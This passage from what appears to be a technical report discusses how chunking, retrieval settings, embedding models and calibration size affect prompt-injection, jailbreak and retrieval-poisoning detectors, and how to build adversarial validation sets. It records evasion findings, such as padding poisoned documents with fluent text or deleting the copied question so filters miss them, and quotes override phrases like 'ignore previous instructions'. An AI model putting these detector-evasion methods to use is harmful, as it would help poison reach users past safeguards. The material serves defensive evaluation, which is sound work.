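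The test is small and uses one retriever. The largest calibration sets for RAGuard and the perplexity filter had 200 documents, so a 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. In three of the four corpora, Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison from templates, and much of it repeats the target question word for word, so the miss rates are hard to apply elsewhere. These limitations could not plausibly explain a gap as large as 1.4% to 66.5%.

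### Longer and shorter chunks

Chunk length matters because a detector has to turn many words into one score. Suppose a detector scores every token and takes the average. If an injection fills m of a chunk's n tokens, its tokens score a on average and the others score b, then:

chunk score = b + (m/n) × (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a 30-token injection gives a 100-token chunk a score of 0.34 and a 400-token chunk a score of 0.16. A threshold of 0.25 catches the injection only in the shorter chunk.

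A detector that takes the highest token score has the opposite problem. The injection scores the same in a chunk of any length, but a longer chunk has more harmless tokens that could cross the threshold. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it, a 100-token chunk triggers a false alarm 1% of the time and a 400-token chunk 3.9% of the time. The assistant still retrieves five chunks per question, so the share of questions with a false alarm rises from about 5% to 18%.

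Kramár and colleagues saw both failures when they moved from short prompts to very long ones. They had used no long prompts to train the probes below or set their thresholds.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Missed attacks, short / long | False alarms, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% / 99.1% | 1.1% / 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% / 87.9% | 0.3% / 0% |
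| Sum of the highest scores (one MultiMax probe) | 9.5% / 0% | 1.1% / 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the bottom row. Averaging over a short window keeps an attack from disappearing into the surrounding text, and one odd token has less influence than it would on a maximum. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a company that goes from 128-token chunks to 512 should expect much smaller effects. The table is more useful for predicting the direction of a detector's errors than their size.

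Kumar and Sahaym tested more ordinary lengths by padding poisoned medical documents with clean sentences until they were as long as the rest of the corpus. The perplexity filter's miss rate rose from 6.2% to 36.1%, and RAGuard's from 0% to 51.9%. The false-positive rates hardly changed, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Kumar and Sahaym shuffled the words of the padding, both filters caught every poisoned document. The filters had missed documents because of the fluent text around the poison rather than their length, which agrees with what Biswas found for ProtectAI v2.

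A new chunk length also moves the chunk boundaries, so an injection that used to sit in one chunk may now be split across two, with neither part enough to trigger the detector. If the detector accepts at most 512 tokens and the software cuts off the rest, an injection at the end of a longer chunk never reaches the detector. Benign and attack examples in the validation set therefore need to pass through the same chunking software as the live documents.

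### Top-k and approximate search

Retrieving more chunks per question doesn't change the scores from a detector that reads only text, but it makes a false alarm more likely for each question. At a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk, going from five chunks to ten raises the share of questions with at least one false alarm from about 5% to almost 10%. The rate per chunk may also change, since results further down the ranking are less relevant and may come from other sources.

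Detectors that compare the results with one another are more sensitive. RAGDefender groups the results, estimates how many are malicious and removes that number of the most similar ones. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released versions of RAGDefender and TrustRAG on ten documents per question, five clean and five poisoned. They then repeated the test on just the five that the retriever ranked highest. These figures are for poison without the copied question:

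| Filter | Documents screened | Clean documents removed | Poisoned documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 10 | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 7.7% | 85.0% |
| RAGDefender | 10 | 7.0% | 83.0% |
| RAGDefender | 5 | 24.6% | 59.6% |

With the shorter list, RAGDefender removed more than three times as large a share of the clean documents and a smaller share of the poisoned ones, although the documents, embeddings and software were the same. The 95% confidence intervals for its false-positive rates don't overlap (3.6% to 10.6% with the longer list and 19.7% to 29.9% with the shorter one), whereas TrustRAG's do. The mix of clean and poisoned documents also changed, because the top five contained 2.4 poisoned documents on average, but a deployed filter would face the same change if someone lowered k.

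DRS may also have missed its 1% target on every corpus partly because it was calibrated on the top 50 results for each question but screened only the top ten. Clean documents that rank near the top might have different embeddings from those further down. Some of the error could also come from the small calibration set, which drew on only 20 questions.

Search settings affect which chunks a search returns even when k stays the same. Large indices use approximate search, which checks only the most promising regions and often uses compressed embeddings. This is faster, but it misses some of the chunks closest to the question. Recall is the share of the closest chunks that the search finds. Searching fewer regions saves time but lowers recall, and other chunks replace the ones it misses.

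Recall can also fall as an index grows, even if no one changes a setting. Sharma (2026), in *IVF-TQ*, fitted a common compression method to an initial sample and then added a stream of new vectors. Recall dropped by 4.2 percentage points when the vectors arrived in their original order, and by 3.9 points when Sharma shuffled them to make the new data resemble the old. The drop therefore didn't require a change in content. Both drops occurred when the method had little memory per vector, and it stayed stable when it had enough.

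Sharma measured recall, not detector scores, and the paper promotes a competing index design. If k is five, a 4-point loss in recall would replace about one chunk for every five questions. That is probably too little to change the false-positive rate much for a detector that reads only text, unless most of the replacements come from a source with unusual scores.

### A new embedding model

A new embedding model can change the meaning of a similarity score. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum, but models differ in the values they give to unrelated texts. In an example from software engineering, *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026) used eight embedding models to look for C functions that engineers could reuse in other products. For each model, they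 chose the highest similarity cut-off that kept every pair of functions passing their other compatibility checks. The cut-offs ranged from 0.528 for MPNet to 0.915 for E5-small.

Talukder and colleagues' dataset has only 184 functions, so the exact values won't apply to company documents, but their results show how much similarity scores can depend on the embedding model. They report that E5-small gives most pairs of distinct functions a similarity near 0.85, which would count as a strong match under MPNet's cut-off. A detector that flags any pair of chunks above 0.8 could work well with MPNet but flag almost everything with E5-small.

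Whether rebuilding an index changes a detector's similarity scores depends on where the detector gets its embeddings. TrustRAG computes its own with a separate model, so a new embedding model in the index changes which documents reach TrustRAG but not the similarity between any two of them. Even changing a filter's own embeddings may have little effect. Kumar and Sahaym tested variants of the embedding and the cut-off rule on ten documents per question, and none changed a rate by more than 2.8 points. The choice of embedding may have mattered so little because the five poisoned documents for each question closely resemble one another.

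Other detectors take similarities straight from the retriever. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, retrieve 20 documents for a question and then use each document as a query of its own. Poisoned documents aimed at the same question tend to cluster together, so a search that starts from one of them produces a ranking much like the original. BiRD measures the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Its score is:

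score = similarity to the question / (1 − rank correlation)

BiRD removes documents that score above 2.5. Suppose a document has a rank correlation of 0.65 and a similarity to the question of 0.6. It scores 1.7, so BiRD keeps it. If a new embedding model raises the similarity to 0.9 without changing the rankings, the document scores 2.6 and BiRD removes it.

A new source can also change this score even if the model stays the same. BiRD calculates the correlation only over documents that appear in both rankings, and sets it to zero if there are fewer than two. When new documents displace the old ones from the second ranking, a poisoned document's correlation can fall to zero. Its score is then its similarity to the question, which with cosine similarity is at most 1, well below 2.5. The company could therefore add a harmless source and fail to catch poisoned documents that were already in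 the index.

Changing the embedding model for DRS requires embedding the clean documents again and recomputing the directions in which they hardly vary, as well as setting a new threshold, because those directions are specific to each model's coordinates. A model with more dimensions also needs more clean documents. Kumar and Sahaym discovered this by accident when they first fitted DRS to 199 clean documents with 384-dimensional embeddings, and it blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents. After they corrected the fit and used more documents, it blocked 3.5%.

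Detectors that store reference examples depend on which examples they store. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference set many times, keeping the test prompts the same and recalibrating the threshold each time. On the Mistral model, detection of SAA jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100% across these draws. Replacing old reference examples with documents from a new source therefore changes the scoring, and the old detection rates no longer apply.

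### One threshold across three retrievers

Gao and colleagues offer the main evidence that a threshold can still work after such changes. Using MS MARCO, a dataset of web-search questions, they set BiRD's threshold at 2.5 based on the scores of documents made by PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers. They then tested the same threshold against a prompt-injection attack on that dataset, with three retrievers that each use a different embedding model. Fewer attacks succeeded with BiRD than with any of three rival defences, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the threshold generalises well.

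That comparison leaves out the system with no defence, whose results appear elsewhere in the paper. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model:

| Retriever | Injection, no defence | Injection, BiRD | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, BiRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 26% | 27% | 85% | 24% |
| ANCE | 26% | 22% | 86% | 17% |
| DPR | 26% | 25% | 88% | 27% |

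BiRD made almost no difference to how often the injection attack succeeded. It did better than the other defences because the attack succeeded more often with them than with no defence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one attack catches another.

The results for PoisonedRAG are better. With the same threshold, BiRD cut the attack's success rate by at least 61 percentage points for every retriever, so changing the embedding model doesn't always make an old threshold useless. Protection varied more on Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, where 8% of attacks succeeded with ANCE and 30% with DPR.

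These figures don't measure the false-positive rate, which the paper doesn't report. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold from poisoned documents alone, so nothing in the procedure limited false alarms. Without an attack, BiRD reduced the share of correct answers on MS MARCO from 78–81% to 59–64%, depending on the retriever. This suggests that it removed many harmless documents that the model needed.

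The injection test also kept the dataset, the language model and the number of retrieved documents the same. A company that adds tickets, lengthens its chunks and replaces its embedding model changes several things at once. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Kumar and Sahaym compared a detector's scores on the same corpus before and after it was re-chunked or re-embedded. Until someone does, an operator can measure the shift only by scoring samples of benign chunks from the old and new indices.

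## Building an adversarial validation set and what it costs

Comparing an old index with a new one requires benign chunks that someone has checked, and measuring a detection rate requires attacks that work. Text is easy to find, but reading it takes most of the labour, because public attack collections contain many prompts that aren't attacks and logs of ordinary traffic contain a few attacks.

For the company with the document assistant, the work runs roughly in this order:

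| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or write attacks | Download public sets, vary known attacks | Experts write attacks aimed at this detector |
| Confirm that they work | Run each one against the company's model and score the result | An expert checks the scoring and settles doubtful cases |
| Label | Sort out obvious cases by keyword | An expert writes the rules, trained readers apply them |
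| Remove near-duplicates | Nearly all of it | Someone chooses the similarity cut-off |
| Add difficult benign examples | Search real documents for suspicious wording | Trained readers confirm that the text is harmless |
| Place attacks in documents | Insert, chunk, embed and retrieve | Someone checks that a sample reads plausibly |
| Record date, source and family | Date and source | An expert assigns the family |

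An operator has to remove near-duplicate attacks before inserting them into documents, because software that compares whole texts may not recognise the same sentence inside two different reports. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) compared texts by the short runs of letters they share. For some of their test sets, they used a similarity threshold of 0.90 (out of 1) to find examples too close to the training data. They also kept every paraphrase or disguised copy in the same part of the dataset as its original. An operator who retrains on some attacks and tests on others needs to do the same, or the test will include reworded versions of attacks the detector was trained on.

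Assigning attacks to families takes judgement. When two graduate annotators sorted 150 of Shire and Kim's attacks into six families, they agreed on 81% of them. Many attacks combine techniques, such as role-play combined with a request for the system prompt, so the labelling rules should state which label to use in those cases.

### Confirming that an attack works

A text can look like an attack without changing what the model does. Piet and colleagues built an automated test for universal jailbreaks. It finds the harmful request in a prompt, replaces it with ten others one at a time, and sends each version to a small language model. Each of the ten asks for a different kind of harm, and the model normally refuses them all without a jailbreak.

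A working universal jailbreak produces many kinds of harm across the ten answers. A prompt that works only for its original request tends to produce the same kind of harmful answer each time, despite the swap. The test accepts a prompt when the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had originally drawn a harmful answer.

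Injections need a different check because the attacker usually wants the AI agent to take an action. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, entrants wrote text for an agent to read in a tool output, and the test environment checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. Even this check sometimes failed, and human judges had to rule on disputed entries.

Automated scoring is riskier when software also writes the attacks. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacking program for making a model likely to print a target phrase. The program learned to repeat a string, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

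Whether an attack works depends on the model, so each record should include the model's name and the date of the test. The company can keep attacks that fail against its current model, since a replacement may be more vulnerable, but it should report the detection rate for these attacks separately. Otherwise, the overall miss rate would make a detector that misses only harmless attempts look worse than it is.

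### Placing attacks in documents

The simplest way to build the set is to insert an attack into a copy of a real document and keep the original as a benign example, so that the two differ only in the attack. The insertion point should vary, and the live software should chunk both copies.

Shire and Kim show why the benign copy matters. They took 333 attacks and 333 harmless prompts and changed all of them in the same three ways: wrapping them in the format of a tool's output, surrounding them with other text, and adding an official-looking opening. Their best detector flagged 81% of the harmless versions. If they had changed only the attacks, the detector would have seemed excellent at finding attacks in unusual formats. The 81% doesn't predict how often the detector would flag ordinary documents, because the harmless prompts already contained suspicious wording, and the detector flagged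 38% of such prompts unchanged.

A planted document must also be one the assistant would retrieve. Kumar and Sahaym embed each edited document again, repeat the search, and count an attack as successful only if the retriever still returns the document, the false claim is intact, and the document passes the filter. An operator who skips the retrieval check may spend time on attacks that would never reach the model.

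### What the reading costs

Piet and colleagues publish enough counts to estimate the labour of collecting jailbreaks. They started with 3,219 prompts that an earlier project had labelled as jailbreaks, and removing duplicates left 2,674. They then used keyword rules to discard 1,036 single-purpose role-play stories, and people read the remaining 1,638. Many of these were harmless prompts, instructions for users, or harmful requests with no jailbreak. The paper reports a final yield of 900, although its counts add up to 938. Either way, only about a third of the deduplicated prompts were usable.

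They also had to clean the benign data. Software sent each WildChat prompt to a language model and flagged those that drew a harmful answer. People read the 1,200 flagged prompts and found 54 jailbreaks. These made up only 0.27% of the roughly 19,700 prompts in the set, but they could have made a strict threshold too high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the quantile rule places the threshold at about the twentieth-highest benign score. If the 54 jailbreaks had taken the top 54 places, the detector would have missed 34 of them and flagged no harmless prompts. An operator with little time should therefore at least read the highest-scoring examples in the benign calibration set.

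The hours below assume two minutes per prompt:

| Task | Prompts read | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate jailbreaks | 1,638 | 55 | About 900 usable jailbreaks |
| Supposedly benign prompts | 1,200 | 40 | 54 jailbreaks removed |

At two minutes per prompt, the total is about 95 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. The two-minute figure is a guess, since many jailbreaks run to several paragraphs but an experienced reader recognises some at a glance. The total could be 24 hours at thirty seconds per prompt or 189 hours at four minutes. A second reader for every prompt would double the total. These estimates exclude writing the labelling rules and building the software.

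At two minutes per prompt, each usable jailbreak took less than four minutes of reading. This took little time because forum users had already written the prompts. The company's benign chunks should be even quicker to check. If a hundred-word chunk takes thirty seconds, one person can check 1,000 in about eight hours.

### Paying people to break the detector

The validation set also needs attacks from people trying to get past the company's detector, because forum users didn't write their jailbreaks for that purpose. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, an average of $500 per challenge, and more than 500 people took part. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and the seven highest scorers overall won between $250 and $8,000.

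Nasr and colleagues report 635 successful attacks across several of the defences they tested, so the prize money came to no more than about $31 per attack. The full cost was higher because the organisers also ran the platform, paid for the models and judged disputes. Most entrants won nothing, so the prize fund doesn't measure what their work would cost at an hourly wage. A company that hires two or three specialists would probably pay more per attack.

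Automated attacks need less human time but succeed less often. In 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and an automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the people because it counts hundreds of entrants as a single attacker. It makes sense to run the automated search first and pay people to work on what it couldn't break.

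A validation set made only from the competition's winning entries may also contain unusually short attacks. Entrants lost a point for every token they used, which encouraged them to shorten attacks that already worked, and real attackers have no such incentive.

### Shortcuts in cheaper attacks

Public datasets, templates and model-written attacks cost far less than a competition. But attacks made in the same way often share a feature unrelated to their being attacks, and a detector can score well by finding that feature.

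Shire and Kim used a language model to write extra examples of two types of attack that were scarce in public data. These examples made up 801 of the 2,070 attacks in their test set. They scored detectors with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Their best detector scored 0.997 on the model-written examples and 0.983 on the rest, so its shortfall from a perfect score was almost six times larger on the real examples. Part of the difference may come from the two attack types being easier to recognise.

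A larger effect comes from a single line of code in PoisonedRAG, which puts the target question at the start of every poisoned passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question from the attack's own released passages and changed nothing else:

| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| TrustRAG | 0% | 7.0% |

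RAGuard's false-positive rate fell only from 6.5% to 6.1%, so the filter wasn't just flagging fewer passages overall. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, so an attacker would lose little by leaving the question out. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of RAGuard, and the original might behave differently, but the comparison uses the same version in both conditions.

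Poisoned passages that contain the question are valid test cases, since real attackers may copy PoisonedRAG's method, but a set is flawed if every poisoned passage contains the question. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and confirmed that 8 used poison that included the question. Another 5 had a different giveaway, such as length or repetition, and for 6 they couldn't tell from the published material.

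### Two statistics and two simple rules

Kumar and Sahaym propose two statistics that an operator can calculate before running any detector:

containment = share of poisoned documents that include their target question word for word

length overlap = share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents

Containment ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. Suppose the middle 90% of the company's clean chunks have 80 to 210 words. If 60 of 200 poisoned chunks fall in that range, the length overlap is 0.3, and a detector could find most of the other 140 from their length alone. High containment and low length overlap are both warning signs.

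On their own test sets, the two statistics came out as follows:

| Poisoned set | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge, question deleted | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The legal overlap reflects the corpus more than the attack. Every clean legal chunk had exactly 150 words, so anything shorter or longer counted as outside the range. An index with fixed-length chunks will produce the same result.

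To test how well each of these features identifies poison by itself, Kumar and Sahaym turned each into a crude detector. A rule that checked only length caught every poisoned medical document with no false positives. A rule that looked for the question caught all the poison in the general set at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but missed 88% of it once the question was removed. If a rule this simple does as well as the company's detector, the test can't show that the detector recognises anything beyond the feature the rule uses.

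An operator can pad poisoned documents that are too short, but the padding may change more than their length. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned medical documents with shuffled words, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%. The padding probably reduced the similarity between documents, which TrustRAG relies on.

A test set can have good values on both statistics and still contain some other shortcut. The statistics are also poor predictors of how individual detectors will perform. They predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. They are better for rejecting a bad test set than for estimating a particular detector's performance.

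Prompt injections and jailbreaks usually have no target question to look for. A reasonable substitute is to find the most common phrases in the attack set and test a rule that flags only text containing them. If "ignore previous instructions" appears in 70% of the attacks, a detector that catches 75% of them catches only slightly more than a search for that phrase would.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

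Shortcuts are harder to see when a set combines many public sources, because each source has its own format and subjects. The usual test is to shuffle all the examples together, train a detector on some and test it on the rest, so the detector has already trained on other examples from every source in the test.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this helps by training linear probes on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples in total. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin trained each probe on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. In the stricter test, which Fomin calls leave-one-dataset-out, each probe was trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out.

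With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across the four models, the ordinary test gave results 8.0 to 16.5 points higher.

One likely reason for the gap is that many sources contain only one class. Six of the datasets were all attacks and five were all benign, so a probe could classify their examples correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier could identify an example's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that this caused the gap, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. There was also a 12.5-point gap on datasets with both classes, so single-class sources can't be the whole explanation.

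Fomin's AUROC calculation may exaggerate the gap, because the stricter figure pools scores from probes trained on different data. A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell by 1 to 25 points on all six datasets for which Fomin had a separate test set.

One of those six is directly relevant to a company about to connect its mailboxes. When the training data included emails from Enron, a former energy company, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. When the training data included no Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two tests used different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

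Fomin works at Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. The main comparison covers only probes. Each of the 17 retraining runs takes minutes for a small probe, but they could be expensive for a large detector, and an operator who buys a detector can't retrain it.

To estimate the false-positive rate on a new source, the operator can choose a threshold using every benign source except one, measure the rate on the held-out source, and repeat this for each source. If the results range from 0.5% to 9%, it would be optimistic to expect 1% from the next source. The same approach works for attacks if the operator reports each family separately. It doesn't measure what happens when attackers adapt, and it will underestimate the risk if all the sources resemble one another.

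### Difficult benign examples

A random sample of chunks may contain few of the harmless texts most likely to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 such texts. They found 872 by searching three public collections of prompts and conversations for topics such as security and system prompts. They wrote the other 600 themselves, 75 for each of eight categories, including security lessons, fiction and technical documentation.

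The public examples were chosen by subject, not by whether a detector had flagged them. An operator should do the same, since a set made from one detector's false alarms will make that detector look worse than any other. The operator could start with the company's security policies, training material and support instructions.

The researchers' best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts at a threshold of 0.5, but 31% of the difficult public examples and 48% of the ones they had written. Instructions caused many of these false positives. The detector flagged 59% of the public examples that gave the model a role or told it to carry out a command, compared with 25% of the others. A simpler detector gave a score of 0.717 even to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

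Shire and Kim then added 419 difficult benign examples of the handwritten kind to the training data and trained the detector again:

| Difficult benign examples | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

None of the test examples appeared in the training data, but the handwritten ones were similar to it in style. Someone who tested only on the handwritten examples would have concluded that the problem was solved. Difficult examples in a validation set should therefore come mainly from real documents, and results on handwritten ones should be reported separately.

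The difficult examples also need to stay out of the benign calibration set, apart from those that a random sample picks up naturally. Suppose the company adds 100 of them to 1,000 ordinary chunks, and 31 score higher than every ordinary chunk. A threshold set to flag 1% of the combined set would fall at the eleventh-highest score, which belongs to a difficult example. The detector would then flag none of the ordinary chunks in the set, but it would catch fewer attacks than it could at the false-alarm rate the company allows.

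Labelling these examples doesn't always need an expert. Two annotators each judged 200 of them, the second without seeing the first one's labels or any detector's scores. They agreed on whether the text was benign in 199 cases, but on whether it was about security in only 151. A trained reader can judge whether text is benign, but "about security" needs a more careful definition. At two minutes per reading, labelling all 200 twice would have taken about 13 hours.

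### Keeping the set current

An operator can divide the validation set into a frozen core and a rolling part. The core's examples never change, which is necessary for comparing this year's detector with last year's. The rolling part holds the recent examples needed to set a threshold for today's traffic. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, so it is a suggestion, and the time limits below are only starting points.

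The frozen core contains benign documents and attacks from every family known on the day the company creates it. For each file in their benchmark, Shire and Kim publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The company can do the same. It should store both the original documents and the chunks made from them. If a text-only detector's scores on the stored chunks change, someone has changed the detector. If those scores stay the same but the rates change when the live software chunks the originals again, the new chunking is responsible. If a detector uses embeddings or compares search results, the company has to save those embeddings or results too.

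The rolling part contains recent benign chunks, in the same proportions as the traffic, and newly confirmed attacks. The company uses it to set the threshold and measure current detection rates for each attack family. Suppose the company reads 100 candidate attacks and 300 benign chunks each month. This takes about six hours at the reading times assumed above, and produces about 55 usable attacks if the yield matches that of Piet and colleagues.

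Clear rules for removing items keep people from improving the results by accident:

- A benign chunk leaves the rolling part when its source leaves the index or after six months.
- An attack leaves when it no longer works against the current model and nobody has seen it in traffic or public reports for six months. It has to meet both conditions, because people go on sending jailbreaks that have stopped working.
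- An example used to train the detector leaves at once, along with its paraphrases and disguised copies.
- When the company changes its policy on a subject, it relabels the affected examples and notes the date.
- Nobody removes an example because the detector handles it well or badly. Dropping attacks that the detector always catches lowers the detection rate, and dropping those it always misses raises it, though the detector is no different.

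The company should archive retired items with the date and reason, so that it can repeat an old test or bring an attack back when it changes its language model. It will eventually need to replace the frozen core too, because the attacks get old and staff who see the same results every month start to tune the detector to them. When it replaces the core, it should run the same detector on both the old and new cores, so that it can tell a change in the detector from a change in the test.

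## How many examples a threshold needs

A threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest 1% of benign scores, and a small calibration set contains very few of those. With the 300 benign chunks the company reads each month, the threshold is the third-highest score. The 297 lower scores have almost no influence on it, but a single unusual chunk with a high score can change it substantially.

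### A few high scores set the threshold

Statisticians can work out how far chance might move the false-positive rate. Suppose the n benign examples are independent, come from the same traffic that the detector will screen, and have no tied scores. If the operator uses the k-th highest score as the threshold, the true false-positive rate on future traffic follows a beta distribution, which describes an uncertain proportion:

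true false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The n scores divide future benign traffic into n + 1 slices: inputs that will score above the highest example, inputs between the highest and the second highest, and so on. Each slice holds 1/(n + 1) of the traffic on average, though its actual size depends on which examples the operator drew. The threshold flags the top k slices, so the average false-positive rate is k/(n + 1), regardless of how the detector's scores are distributed.

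*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this result to Vladimir Vovk and states it for the share of inputs that stay within a limit, which here means the share not flagged. With the company's million chunks a day, it gives these ranges:

| Benign examples | Threshold | Target | 95% range of the true rate | False alarms a day |
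|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd highest | 1% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 1,200 to 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% | 4,800 to 17,000 |
| 2,000 | 20th highest | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 6,100 to 15,000 |
| 1,000 | Highest | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.37% | 25 to 3,700 |
| 20,000 | 20th highest | 0.1% | 0.06% to 0.15% | 610 to 1,500 |

The relative error depends mainly on k. The standard deviation of the true rate is roughly its average divided by √k, which is about 70% of the average when k is 2, 22% when k is 20 and 10% when k is 100. A target ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many examples for the same relative precision. Six months of the company's monthly batches would give 1,800 chunks, a reasonable number for a 1% target but far too few for a 0.1% target.

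*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, but its illustration uses a 10% error rate. At that rate, k, the number of scores at or above the threshold, is about 100, and the true error rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With a 1% target, 1,000 examples give only ten scores at or above the threshold.

Repeating an experiment doesn't reveal this error if every run uses the same calibration set. Kumar and Sahaym ran their tests with five random seeds but the same calibration questions. They note that the variation between runs therefore doesn't include the uncertainty in their thresholds.

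An error in the threshold can also change the detection rate a lot. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, lowering the threshold slightly raised the share of SAA jailbreaks that MTK caught on Llama-2 from about a tenth to all of them. Their calibration set held about 1,000 real user prompts, so chance alone could have put a nominal 5% rate anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.4%. Another sample of the same size might have given a very different detection rate.

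### Leaving a margin for chance

The ordinary quantile rule is designed to meet the target false-positive rate on average, so the actual rate is often higher. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on each. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation didn't help.

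Their solution belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The operator chooses a limit α for the false-positive rate and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For a threshold at the k-th highest of n benign scores:

P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The sum is the probability that fewer than k of the n examples come from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign traffic. When that happens, the k-th highest score lies below the correct cut-off, so the threshold is too low.

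The operator calculates this probability for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the largest k for which it is at most δ. With 2,000 examples, a 1% limit and δ = 5%, the answer is 13:

| Benign examples | Ordinary k | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | k with δ = 5% | Average rate with that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 40% | None | None |
| 300 | 3 | 42% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46% | 5 | 0.50% |
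| 2,000 | 20 | 47% | 13 | 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49% | 84 | 0.84% |

The safer threshold is higher, so it catches fewer attacks. More calibration data allows a smaller margin for chance, which lowers the threshold and reduces the number of missed attacks. An operator who can tolerate an occasional 1.3% false-positive rate may reasonably prefer the ordinary rule, but one with a contractual limit of 1% should use the stricter rule.

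With 200 examples, even the highest score isn't safe enough. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 comes from the top 1% of traffic, and then any threshold chosen from them is too low. Tong and colleagues give the minimum number:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this gives 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. An operator with fewer examples has to relax the limit, accept a larger risk of exceeding it or collect more data.

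*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that avoids the minimum number of examples, for problems such as rare diseases where more examples may not exist. The method assumes that the data in both classes follow bell curves, then calculates the threshold from the fitted curves. This is risky for a detector with a strict threshold because a curve can fit most of the scores well and still be badly wrong in the top 1%. A detector also has less need for this method, because benign chunks are much easier to find than patients with a rare disease.

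Tied scores can break the guarantee. If 40 of 2,000 benign chunks score exactly 1, a rule that flags scores at or above the 13th highest will flag all 40. Flagging only scores above that value preserves the guarantee, but here it would flag nothing. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting the number of distinct scores with any threshold, which would expose this problem.

### Checking a very low false-positive rate

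An operator can check a finished threshold on fresh benign examples. If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarms among n examples is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

no false alarms in n examples → true rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence

About 3,000 benign examples with no false alarms are enough to bound the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. With one false alarm, the same bound needs about 4,700 examples, and with two it needs about 6,300. The operator has to fix the number of examples in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes a bad threshold too likely to pass.

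Attacks are rare in the company's traffic, so a person doesn't need to read most of these chunks. At 1 attack in 10,000, almost all of 3,000 recent chunks are benign, and someone needs to read only the ones the detector flags. If it flags none, it has produced no false positives in that sample. Reading all 3,000 at thirty seconds each would take 25 hours.

### Detection rates for each attack family

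Attack sets are usually much smaller than benign sets, and dividing them into families makes the numbers smaller still. If the detector catches 45 of 50 attacks, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The Wilson interval, which gives these figures, works well for small samples. For a measured rate p on m attacks, with z = 1.96:

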